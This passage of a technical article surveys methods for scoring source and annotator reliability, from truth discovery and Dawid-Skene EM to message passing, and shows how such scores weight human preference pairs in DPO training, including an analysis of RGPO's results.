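- ln τ(s) for each claim that the hypothesis makes true
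- ln((1 – τ(s)) × p) for each claim that it makes false, where p is the chance that a source which errs on that item picks that particular wrong answer

With two possible answers, p is 1. In the nine-pair table, the majority's labels then score –20.6 and the correct labels score –17.2. The correct labels make the table about thirty times more probable than the majority's labels do, because they leave A and B with no errors. Fang and colleagues' criterion would therefore rank a method that chose X on pair 9, such as TruthFinder with γ = 1, above majority voting or Sums.

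Like HITS, the formula can't distinguish truth from consistent error, because it gives exactly the same score, –17.2, to the hypothesis that Y is the better response in all nine pairs. The criterion also assumes that sources err independently, so it shares the main weakness of the methods it is meant to evaluate.

On synthetic data, it nonetheless identified the best method in each scenario. In the last column's scenario, it ranked all twelve methods about as well as one could by scoring them against known answers for 40% of the items. Where almost all the other methods failed, it ranked them poorly.

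Fang and colleagues also tested the methods on a harder version of the book data. They removed the records with only minor conflicts and scored each author's name separately. Majority voting had a precision of 0.749, Sums 0.851, TruthFinder 0.847 and 2-Estimates 0.863. The three methods that score sources therefore beat majority voting by 10 to 11 percentage points, whereas the differences in the 2014 test of the book data were negligible. The two tests are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that scoring sources helps most on items where sources disagree. In this test too, correct answers were known for less than 8% of the books.

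### What a reasonable algorithm should do

Precision on a test set doesn't explain why an algorithm fails. Singleton and Booth borrowed a different approach from the theory of voting. They listed properties, or axioms, that an algorithm's rankings of sources and claims should have, and examined which of them can hold at the same time.

In the main example, four workers label two images. The first and second workers disagree on the first image, and nobody else labels it. On the second image, the second, third and fourth workers agree, and the first worker contradicts them. Most people would trust the second worker's label for the first image. Sums also favors it, with scores of 1 for the second worker, about 0.71 for the third and fourth, and 0 for the first.

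Their axioms include the following:

- Coherence: if one source's claims are at least as believable as another's when matched one to one, and at least one is more believable, the source ranks higher. The same holds for claims and the sources behind them.
- Symmetry: rankings depend on the pattern of claims and not on anyone's name.
- Unanimity and groundedness: no claim ranks above one that every source makes, and none ranks below one that nobody makes.
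- Monotonicity: a claim that gains a supporter moves strictly ahead of the claims it was tied with.
- Per-component independence: if two groups of sources and items have no connection, claims in one group do not affect the ranking inside the other.

Singleton and Booth also consider a rule that the ranking of two answers to an item should depend only on the votes on that item. Voting theorists respect a similar axiom, but here the rule excludes the evidence from other items that settles the disputed image. Singleton and Booth proved that no algorithm can satisfy this rule together with coherence, symmetry and monotonicity. Majority voting satisfies the rule and every axiom in the list except coherence, and truth discovery is meant to correct that failure.

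Symmetry looks harmless, but it limits what any of these algorithms can get out of a table of claims. Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
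| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

They say that truth discovery accepts all of Source 2's claims and so picks Hawaii for Obama, against the majority, and Porbandar for Gandhi, where the vote is tied. Those answers are right, but no algorithm that satisfies symmetry can get them from this table without outside information that distinguishes Source 2 from Source 3. The two sources agree with each other on three politicians, and each agrees with Source 1 on one. Swapping Source 2 with Source 3 and Washington with Obama leaves the pattern of claims unchanged, so an algorithm that chooses Virginia for Washington must also choose Kenya for Obama, and it has no basis for preferring Porbandar to Mumbai.

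Singleton and Booth were surprised to find that Sums fails their more fundamental axioms, and they propose changes that partly fix this. Sums is coherent, because each final score is proportional to a sum of the scores on the other side. It also satisfies symmetry, unanimity and groundedness. It fails the other two axioms in the list because its update rule shrinks scores in weakly connected groups to zero, as in HITS.

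Adding a fifth worker to the four-worker example breaks monotonicity. In the original example, the first worker shares no claim with anyone, so both of that worker's labels score zero. The fifth worker labels only the disputed image and agrees with the first worker. That label should now rank above the first worker's other label. But before normalisation, the scores in this group of two grow by a factor of 2.62 per round, while those of the other three workers grow by 3.41, so both labels still score zero after normalisation.

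Adding two more workers is enough to break per-component independence. If they agree with each other on two unrelated images, their scores grow by a factor of 4 per round. The scores of all four original workers then fall to zero, so claims about images they never saw erase the ranking among them. Singleton and Booth found unconnected groups in real data sets, so developers who use Sums can expect this problem. Scoring each connected group separately avoids it, but scores in different groups can't then be compared.

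### From tables to web text

The largest real data set, biographies from Wikipedia, gives an idea of how the methods perform at web scale. It contains 10.9 million claims by 771,132 sources. The versions of Accu that check for copying compare every pair of sources, and Waguih and Berti-Équille could not run them within their time and memory limits. SimpleLCA multiplied so many small probabilities that the results rounded to zero, although using logarithms would fix that. TruthFinder finished in 45 seconds and majority voting in three.

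The methods that did finish hardly differed from majority voting, so speed was not the main obstacle. The average source made only 14 claims, and the average item had 1.05 different answers, so at most about 5% of the items involved any conflict. Agreement on the remaining items is weak evidence of which sources are reliable. Li and colleagues mention one study in which removing items without conflict improved the results, but they advise caution because removing them also changes the source scores.

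Software has to extract the claims on ordinary web pages from text and put them in a table. It also has to recognise that "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" are the same answer, or that "John Smith" and "Smith, John" are the same person. A false claim in the table may be an error by the software, and an algorithm that ignores this possibility will count the error against the website. Li and colleagues describe an extension of truth discovery that accounts for uncertainty in the extraction.

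Language models train on the text itself, and much of it, such as short stories and code, makes no checkable claims for these algorithms to compare. Neither Waguih and Berti-Équille nor Fang and colleagues trained a model on the sources that scored best. Their tests measure how well the algorithms recover facts, but a website with accurate opening hours may still be poor material for teaching a model to write.

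## Reliability as the probability of being right

HITS scores have no unit. C's score of 0.845 in the nine-pair table means that C has less support than A, but it isn't an estimate of how often C is right, so there is no principled way to use it to decide how many votes like C's should outweigh one of A's. In probability models, a source's reliability is the probability that its answer is right, and the weight of its vote follows from that definition.

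### The weight of a vote

The simplest of these, the one-coin model, assumes that each source has the same probability p of being right on each two-way item, independently of the other sources. The value of p can differ between sources. Suppose for now that we know every source's p, and that X and Y are equally likely to be the better response before anyone votes.

A source chooses X with probability p if X is better and with probability 1 – p if Y is better. Its vote for X therefore multiplies the odds that X is better by p/(1 – p), and a vote for Y divides the odds by the same factor. Because the sources err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

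- log-odds that X is better = the sum of ln(p/(1 – p)) over the sources that chose X, minus the same sum over the sources that chose Y

The best rule is a weighted vote in which each source has the weight ln(p/(1 – p)), where p is its probability of being right. If one answer is more common to begin with, the sum also includes its prior log-odds.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. An annotator who answers by tossing a coin has a weight of zero, whereas TruthFinder would give that person 0.69. An annotator who is right 40% of the time has a weight of –0.41, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one.

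### Errors that depend on the answer

One number can't fully describe the reliability of a source that makes one kind of mistake more often than another. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general model for classifying patients from the judgments of several clinicians. It gives each source a confusion matrix with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the source might give. Each entry is the probability that the source gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true.

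Suppose an annotator tends to favor whichever response comes first on the screen:

| | Annotator chooses the first | Annotator chooses the second |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second response is better | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When this annotator chooses the first response, the log-odds that it is the better one rise by ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.86. When the annotator chooses the second, the log-odds in its favor rise by ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48, nearly three times as much, because this annotator rarely chooses the second response when the first is better. The one-coin model would give both votes the same weight. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) notes that the general model also amounts to weighted voting, with a weight that depends on the answer as well as the source.

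Estimating a confusion matrix requires more data than estimating a single accuracy score. With L possible answers, the matrix has L(L – 1) free entries, so a five-point rating scale requires 20 numbers per source. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the confusion-matrix model often overfits small datasets. Preference pairs have only two possible answers, so the matrix requires two numbers per source instead of one.

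### Estimating answers and reliabilities together

In practice nobody knows p. Dawid and Skene estimated it with expectation-maximisation, or EM, an algorithm that some researchers have since built into preference training. For the one-coin model it works as follows:

1. Take the majority's labels as the first estimate of the answers.
2. Set each source's p to the share of its answers that match the current estimate.
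3. Recalculate the probability of each answer from the log-odds formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. From the second round on, the estimates are probabilities, so a source's p is the average probability that its answers are right.

This is mutual reinforcement again, but both rules now follow from one model. Each round makes the observed table at least as probable under that model as it was before.

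In the nine-pair table, A and B match the majority on every pair except pair 9, so each has a weight of ln(8/1) = 2.08. C, D and E each match it on seven pairs, so each has a weight of ln(7/2) = 1.25. On pair 9, the two votes for X now total 4.16 and the three votes for Y total 3.76, so a single EM step corrects the label.

The margin is narrow, and the formula gives X a probability of only 60%. The second round raises this to 96% and the third to over 99.9%, without any new evidence. Each round treats the previous round's reliabilities as exact, and a slight lead for X raises the estimated reliabilities of A and B, which then raises X's probability further.

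EM's estimates also approach 100% for A and B, which would give them infinite weight. Nine correct answers don't justify that. If B had judged only pairs 1, 3 and 5, the first EM step would already put B's reliability at 100%, on the even weaker grounds of three correct answers. EM therefore overrates B's short record, which HITS underrated. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. B's three correct answers then give an estimate of 80%, and C's seven matches out of nine give 73%.

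EM can also stop at a solution that no small change would improve but that is not the best overall. The solution it reaches depends on where it starts, so researchers have looked for better starting points than labels chosen by majority vote.

### Measuring accuracy by agreement

One starting point comes from counting how often sources agree. Two sources agree on a two-way item when both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are p and p′, this happens with probability

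- pp′ + (1 – p)(1 – p′) = ½ + ½(2p – 1)(2p′ – 1)

Suppose each source answers yes-or-no questions, has its own probability p of being right, and makes errors independently of the other sources. Two sources that guess by tossing a coin agree half the time. For any two sources, subtracting one half from their rate of agreement and doubling the result gives the product of their values of 2p – 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses.

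Suppose the first and second of three annotators agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and each of these is the product of the two annotators' values of 2p – 1, where p is the probability of being right. Multiplying the two products that involve the first annotator and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of that annotator's 2p – 1. The square root is 0.8, so p is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second annotator and 70% for the third. It needs no answer key, but it assumes that the square roots are positive, meaning that each annotator is right more than half the time.

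*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses this calculation to start EM for the one-coin model, and a more elaborate version for full confusion matrices. They prove that with enough workers and items, one round of EM from such a start recovers every label with high probability.

In the nine-pair table, the calculation gives exactly 100% for A and B and two-thirds for C, D and E, which match their true records. But the example is unusually tidy. With 100 shared items, a measured agreement rate is typically off by about five percentage points. If the 62% in the three-annotator example came out as 67%, the first annotator's estimated reliability would drop from 90% to 84%, and if it came out as 57%, the estimate would exceed 100%.

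The calculation also works only if the right pairs of annotators share items. If the first and third annotators had no items in common, there would be only two measured products to determine three reliabilities. Four annotators in a ring, each sharing items only with two neighbours, aren't enough either, because doubling 2p – 1 for two annotators on opposite sides and halving it for the other two leaves every measured product the same. Five in a ring would be enough. Ma, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, prove that, in general, agreement identifies the reliabilities if and only if no connected group of annotators can be split into two sets whose members share items only with the other set. A developer can check this before buying any labels.

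### Signed scores and the link to HITS

The same products also connect reliability to hub and authority scores. X can be coded as +1, Y as –1 and a missing answer as 0. A source with reliability p then gives an item's true answer t with probability p and –t otherwise, so its average answer is t(2p – 1). In a complete table, each source's row of average answers is therefore the same list of true answers multiplied by that source's 2p – 1.

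The actual table is the table of average answers plus random noise. The leading singular vectors of a table are two lists, one for the rows and one for the columns, whose product fits the table best. For the table of average answers, these lists are the values of 2p – 1 and the true answers, up to scale and sign. When the noise is small, the actual table gives nearly the same lists.

Kleinberg's hub and authority scores are the leading singular vectors of the link matrix, so HITS performs the same calculation on a different table. In the signed version, each pair's score is the total score of the annotators who chose X minus the total score of those who chose Y. An annotator's score rises by the size of the pair's score if their choice matches its sign, and falls by the same amount otherwise.

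For the nine-pair table this gives, before normalisation:

| Round | A and B, each | C, D and E, each | C's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 27 | 17 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 639 | 349 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 14,643 | 7,673 | 0.524 |
| Limit | – | – | 0.515 |

In the first round, C, D and E fall below two-thirds of A's score, so X wins pair 9. Once the scores converge, the two votes for X total 2 and the three votes for Y total 1.55. Counting disagreement against annotators therefore corrects the label that HITS got wrong.

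The ratio of C's score to A's, 0.515, is still too high. It should be one-third, because A's 2p – 1 is 1 and C's is one-third. Every annotator agrees perfectly with themselves, which inflates the weaker scores. This effect is smaller in a large crowd, where each annotator is a small part of the total.

Signed scores, 2p – 1, also differ from the best weights, which are the log-odds, ln(p/(1 – p)). For sources close to chance, the log-odds are almost twice the signed score, so both give nearly the same relative weights. For excellent sources, the log-odds grow much faster. Five annotators who are right 60% of the time can outvote one who is right 90% of the time under signed scores, but it takes six under the best weights.

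### How many labels each item needs

Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, removed the self-agreement and then worked out how many labels such a method needs. Their algorithm passes messages between items and workers. A(i, j) is worker j's answer to item i, coded +1 or –1, and each round applies two rules:

- message from item i to worker j: x(i→j) = the sum of A(i, k) × y(k→i) over every other worker k who answered item i
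- message from worker j to item i: y(j→i) = the sum of A(k, j) × x(k→j) over every other item k that worker j answered

The worker messages start as random numbers with an average of 1. At the end, an item's label is the sign of the sum of A(i, j) × y(j→i) over its workers. This method differs from the signed scores because of the word "other" in each rule, which keeps a worker's answer from being counted as evidence for itself. If every worker message in the nine-pair table starts at exactly 1, after one exchange A and B each send pair 9 a message of 20, while C, D and E each send 8, so X wins by 40 to 24.

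The number of labels needed depends on the quality of the crowd, which Karger and colleagues measure by q, the average of (2p – 1)² over the workers. In a crowd where some workers are always right and the rest toss coins, q is the share who are always right.

They prove that about (1/q) × log(1/error) labels per item are enough for their algorithm. No method can work with fewer in the worst case, apart from a constant factor, even if it is given every worker's reliability. Majority voting needs about (1/q²) × log(1/error) in the worst case. If one worker in ten is always right and the other nine guess, majority voting needs roughly ten times as many labels.

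A rough calculation shows where the factor comes from. With n labels on an item, the always-right workers give the correct answer an average lead of qn votes, while the guessers' votes scatter by about √n. The lead exceeds the scatter only when n is above 1/q², so majority voting needs about that many labels. A method that can recognise the good workers needs only one of them on the item, which takes about 1/q labels. If all workers are equally reliable, there is nobody to single out, and majority voting also needs only about 1/q labels.

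These results describe how the number of labels needed grows, but they are of little use for planning how many to collect. For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, the proven upper bound is about 565 labels per item, and the proven lower bound is about 7. In simulations with q = 0.3, the algorithm already beat majority voting at five labels per item.

There is also a threshold below which repeating the calculation does harm. If each item has ℓ labels and each worker answers r items, the threshold is

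- (ℓ – 1)(r – 1)q² = 1

Above this threshold, the pattern in the table is stronger than the noise. Below it, Karger and colleagues found that the error grew with every round, so it was better to stop after the first, which is essentially a majority vote. They saw the same behaviour with EM. If three annotators judge each preference pair and q is 0.1, each annotator has to judge more than 51 pairs before scoring the annotators can help.

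They also tested the method on 28 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker judged which of two colors was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colors. The estimated q was 0.175, which put the threshold at about five labels per item. The algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per item.

Choosing the next questions based on the answers so far reduces the cost by at most a constant factor, but this result assumes that workers can't be called back for more questions. A company that employs the same annotators for months can do better by finding the good ones and giving them more of the work.

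### Results on real crowds

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on artificial and real data. In their sparsest artificial dataset, 100 workers each labelled about a fifth of 1,000 items. Majority voting got 18.9% of the labels wrong, the message-passing algorithm 8.3%, and EM started from majority voting 7.7%. The real datasets gave a different picture. The figures are error rates in percent, and the last column is for a method that uses singular vectors and only handles two-way items:

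| Dataset | Majority voting | EM from majority voting | EM from agreement | Message passing | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 | 11.11 | 27.78 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 39.75 | 49.13 |
| Document quality | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 | 51.96 | 42.99 |
| Dog breeds | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 | 31.72 | – |
| Relevance of search results | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 | 42.93 | – |

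EM beat majority voting on all five datasets, and it did about as well from the simple starting point as from the sophisticated one. Message passing matched EM on the bird dataset but did much worse than majority voting on the other four, and worse than random guessing on document quality.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the data violated the method's idealised assumptions. The bird dataset, where every worker labelled every item, suggests that the most important assumption is equal workloads, which Karger and colleagues' proof requires. A worker's message is a sum over items, so when workloads differ, it grows with the number of items the worker labelled, just as a hub score does. EM avoids this problem by using an average.

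Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) observed the effect in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*. They had 25 Mechanical Turk workers label 600 replies from online debates as sarcastic or not, but many workers labelled only a few replies and shared few of them with others. Message passing gave high reliability to the few people who had done most of the work and rated almost everyone else as unreliable. Yet on the 200 replies with reference labels, most workers were right about two-thirds of the time, and some were right on nearly all. Swanson and colleagues concluded that when overlap is low and workloads vary, the algorithm's reliability scores tend to reflect how much workers labelled rather than how accurately they did it.

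They also weighted votes by each worker's average agreement with others, corrected for chance. Sparse overlap distorts this measure too. A careful worker who overlaps with only five others, three of them careless, will look careless. EM's estimates came closest to the workers' actual accuracy but were generally too high.

None of these methods labelled the replies clearly better than majority voting. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers chose as references the 200 replies that message passing had labelled most confidently in an earlier round. The reference labels for the other 400 came from message passing with all 25 votes. Neither set could show where the final labels were wrong and a different method would have corrected them. Still, developers with a few votes from each of many annotators have little reason to expect much from reliability scores.

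Part of the trouble with message passing is that it assumes every worker is either always right or always wrong. Karger and colleagues show that, under this assumption, it is equivalent to belief propagation, a standard inference method. Swanson and colleagues cite later work that replaced this assumption with a more realistic range of reliabilities and substantially improved the results on several real tasks.

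### Scores from an agreement graph

Other methods leave out the probability model and score annotators by their agreement with each other. They treat annotators as points in a network and weight the link between each pair by how often the two agree.

*OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) applies a calculation like PageRank to such a network. For each pair of annotators, it raises e to the power of the share of items on which they agree. It puts the results in a table with a row for each annotator and divides each entry by its row's total, which gives the probability that one annotator recommends another. An annotator's score is the share of time that someone following these recommendations at random would spend on that annotator. These scores weight the annotators' votes.

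Because agreement is mutual, an annotator's score is proportional to the sum of e^(agreement rate) over all annotators, and passing recommendations recursively around the network adds nothing to that sum. Agreement rates lie between 0 and 1, so no score can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. In the nine-pair table, C's score is 0.90 times A's, and Y wins pair 9 by 2.69 to 2.

Dawson and Polikar report that OpinionRank does much better than majority voting, although with weights this similar the two should usually give nearly the same labels. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of 240 photographs that 53 people had labelled as showing a duck or not. OpinionRank was right on 86.7% of them and majority voting on 68.3%. They copied the majority voting figure from an earlier paper, so the two tests may have handled the data differently. Part of the gain could also come from discarding all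 but the top-ranked annotators, which the algorithm allows.

One of their artificial tests is another reason for caution. They report no errors for OpinionRank and an 11.2% error rate for majority voting, a figure again taken from an earlier paper. By their description, about 48 of the 50 annotators in their own data were right at least 95% of the time. A majority vote on that data would almost never be wrong, so the two figures can't come from comparable tests.

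*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that calculates an annotator's reliability from their agreement with others, by default corrected for chance, and their agreement with themselves on items they labelled twice. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much self-agreement counts. The program starts with equal reliabilities, recalculates them from the agreement scores, rescales them to an average of 1, and repeats until they settle. It compares two annotators only if they share enough items, which guards against some of the problems in the sarcasm study.

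Cook and colleagues report two results from their earlier work. Using the reliabilities to combine labels and to weight examples when training a text classifier raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.691 to 0.740. On a project about Chinese news, average agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.465 after they replaced the least reliable annotator. The first result is more informative, because replacing the person who agrees least with the others will usually raise average agreement, whether or not that person was right. Self-agreement has a similar limitation, since someone who consistently applies a mistaken rule gets a perfect score.

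### Three premises

The probability models all assume that each item has one right answer. They also rest on three premises about the sources:

1. The average source beats chance.
2. Sources err independently: once the true answer is fixed, one source's mistake makes another's no more likely.
3. Each source's reliability is the same on every item.

The first premise is necessary because the data can't determine which answers are right. For any list of true answers and reliabilities, replacing every answer with its opposite and every p with 1 – p leaves the whole table exactly as likely as before. For example, if X is better, a source that is right 90% of the time chooses X with probability 0.9. After the swap, Y is better and the source is right 10% of the time, so it still chooses X with probability 0.9. More labels don't help, because both versions predict them equally well.

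The votes alone can't show whether the workers are mostly right or mostly wrong, so a method needs a further assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three usual ones: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers are right at least half the time on average, or one named worker is. Zhang and colleagues make the second assumption, and reverse all their initial estimates if the average comes out below chance. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system that labels data with many short hand-written programs instead of people, makes the same assumption about the programs. Under this assumption, a source that is worse than chance can still be useful, because its votes get a negative weight.

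Karger and colleagues mention that the premise can also be justified by defining the true answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. The average worker then beats chance by definition, but the method estimates a consensus rather than the truth.

The factors in the log-odds formula multiply only if the second premise holds. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time, but two of them copy the third. Their votes have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to outvote an independent annotator who is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20. The three votes should count as one, with a weight of 0.85. Estimating reliabilities from agreement rates makes the error worse, because the three always agree and would each get an estimated reliability of 100%. An attacker with many accounts can exploit the same weakness. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence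 the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model, and describes the model as a simplification that has still proved very useful.

Easy items are enough to violate the third premise. If we add 100 pairs on which all five annotators agree to the nine-pair table, C, D and E match the majority on 107 of 109 pairs, and A and B on 108. In the first EM step, the three weighted votes for Y on pair 9 total 11.9 and the two for X total 9.4. The algorithm converges to a probability of about 90% for Y, although the original nine pairs are unchanged. This would be reasonable if reliability were constant, since three people who are each right 98% of the time would rarely all be wrong. But if the 100 pairs were trivial, agreement on them is no evidence of how well C, D and E judge hard ones.

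Several models relax this premise. GLAD, which Dawson and Polikar use for comparison, gives each item a difficulty and sets the log-odds of a correct answer to the annotator's skill divided by that difficulty. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) goes further and gives every combination of worker and question its own parameter. But modelling difficulty doesn't always improve accuracy. In the Waterbirds results that Dawson and Polikar reproduce, GLAD labelled 60.4% of the photographs correctly, about eight percentage points below majority voting.

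## Weighting human preferences during training

Annotator scores can improve a language model only if they change what the model learns from each preference pair. The effect is easiest to see in direct preference optimization (DPO), because it uses no separate reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write out its loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it is

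- u = β ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) – β ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))
- loss = –ln σ(u)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. The developer sets the constant β. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(–u)) turns any number into a probability. The margin u measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, and σ(u) acts as the model's estimate of the probability that this response is better.

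Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The gradient of the loss determines how hard it pushes, and this push is proportional to

- β × σ(–u)

Leaving out β, the push is 0.5 at the start (u = 0). It falls to 0.12 once the model matches the label at u = 2, and rises to 0.88 if the model conflicts with the label at u = –2. DPO therefore pushes hardest on the labels that conflict with the model, which is useful when those labels are right but harmful when they are wrong.

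Multiplying a preference pair's loss by a weight s also multiplies its gradient by s, so a weight of 0.5 halves the gradient without changing its direction. Halving the weight of every pair would have almost no effect, because common optimizers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. The weights therefore affect training mainly through their sizes relative to each other.

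The factor σ(–u) can outweigh even those differences. Suppose a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and the model has already learned it, with u = 2. Its push is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. A contested pair with a weight of 0.5, on which the model is still undecided (u = 0), has a push of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is more than twice as large.

### Four uses of a score

Suppose the annotators' scores imply that a label is right with probability w. A developer can use this number in four ways:

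- **Correct the label.** If w is below one half, swap the two responses, which reverses the push.
- **Drop the pair.** The model learns nothing from it.
- **Scale the loss.** Multiply the push by a weight that grows with w.
- **Soften the label.** Replace the loss with –w ln σ(u) – (1 – w) ln σ(–u), which changes the push to β × (w – σ(u)).

Scaling the loss and softening the label have different end points. With a scaled loss, the model can always reduce its loss further by raising u, so a low weight only slows it down. With a softened label, the loss is lowest when σ(u) equals w, and raising u further increases it. If w is 0.6, the model settles at a mild preference, with u at about 0.41. If w is 0.5, the model learns to be indifferent between the two responses, whereas if the pair were dropped, its preference would depend on what it learns from other data.

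A developer can soften labels without scoring annotators. If five annotators split 3–2 and each vote enters the training data as its own pair, the total loss on those pairs is lowest at σ(u) = 0.6. Annotator scores change the result only when they make w differ from the share of votes.

Correcting labels is the riskiest use of the scores. If the scores are wrong, correction replaces a good label with a bad one, while dropping the pair would lose only one example.

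### From votes to weights in RGPO

RGPO, short for Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, combines the first three uses. It comes from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The method works as follows:

1. Convert each annotation into a vote for response A, a vote for response B, or a tie.
2. Run EM with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. This also gives the probability that A is better, that B is better, or that they tie, for each pair.
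3. Take the most probable outcome as the label, and drop the pair if that outcome is a tie.
4. Give each annotator a score q, the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix.
5. For each remaining pair, ignore the annotators who voted for a tie. Let P be the share of the other annotators' total score that belongs to those who chose A.
6. Calculate the entropy H = –P log₂ P – (1 – P) log₂(1 – P), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides have equal scores. The agreement is s = 1 – H.
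7. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1).

The tanh function rises from 0 and flattens out towards 1. The scaling coefficient λ, which is 1 by default, controls how much the weight depends on agreement.

Suppose five equally reliable annotators split 3–2. Then P is 0.6, the entropy is 0.971 and the agreement is only 0.029. Since tanh(0.029) is also about 0.029, the weight is half of 1.029, or about 0.51. Other votes among equally reliable annotators give these weights:

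| Vote | P for the larger side | Agreement s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A pair that splits annotators evenly still gets a weight of 0.5, which is 57% of the weight of a unanimous pair. In one example from the training data, four annotators split 2–2 over two lists of ways to keep food warm, but RGPO still labeled one list the winner and trained on the pair.

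The annotators' scores have little effect on these weights. In HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets used to test RGPO, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. If the annotator with the highest score disagrees with the one with the lowest, P is 0.59 and the weight is 0.513, hardly more than for two annotators with equal scores.

In the nine-pair table, EM gives A and B a reliability of 1 and C, D and E a reliability of two-thirds, and it puts the probability that X is the better response in pair 9 above 99.9%. But if these reliabilities serve as the scores q, the two votes for X and the three votes for Y both total 2, so RGPO would correct the label and then give the pair the lowest possible weight. This happens because the agreement formula adds up the scores, although the best weight for a vote is the log-odds of its score. EM already calculates a confidence for each label in step 2, but RGPO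 discards it after choosing the label.

The scores are also hard to interpret as accuracies. An annotator who never declares a tie has a zero in one of the three diagonal entries, so their score can't exceed two-thirds, even if they are right about every pair that has a winner. The average score in MultiPref, the other dataset, was 0.646. Most of its annotators with scores below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, which may explain their low scores more than poor judgment does.

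### Results with RGPO

The RGPO team trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each dataset. MultiPref, which Jha also analysed, has 227 annotators. Their version of HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs with up to six annotations each. They tested DPO and two variants. SimPO drops the reference model and corrects for response length, and IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The standard runs used labels from an unweighted vote and excluded ties.

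Their main test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. A language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and a correction keeps longer responses from winning by length alone. The table gives the corrected win rates in percent.

| Data and method | Llama, standard | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, standard | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.28 | – | 49.12 | – |
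| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 | 63.29 | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 | 42.94 | 54.56 | 55.82 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 | 31.82 | 44.34 | 46.42 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 | 40.32 | 31.01 | 38.46 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 | 38.78 | 47.56 | 48.19 |

RGPO improved all twelve results, by a median of 2.4 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, it improved ten of the twelve.

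The three largest gains all came with SimPO, and two of them were partial recoveries from training runs that had gone badly. On HelpSteer2, standard SimPO cut Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%. Qwen's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower after every HelpSteer2 run than before training, with or without RGPO.

### How much of the gain comes from dropping pairs

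The researchers also tested the two halves of RGPO separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| EM labels only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Weighting alone raised the score by 0.2 points on one test and lowered it by 1.2 on the other. The EM labels alone produced about 70% of the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 60% on Arena-Hard.

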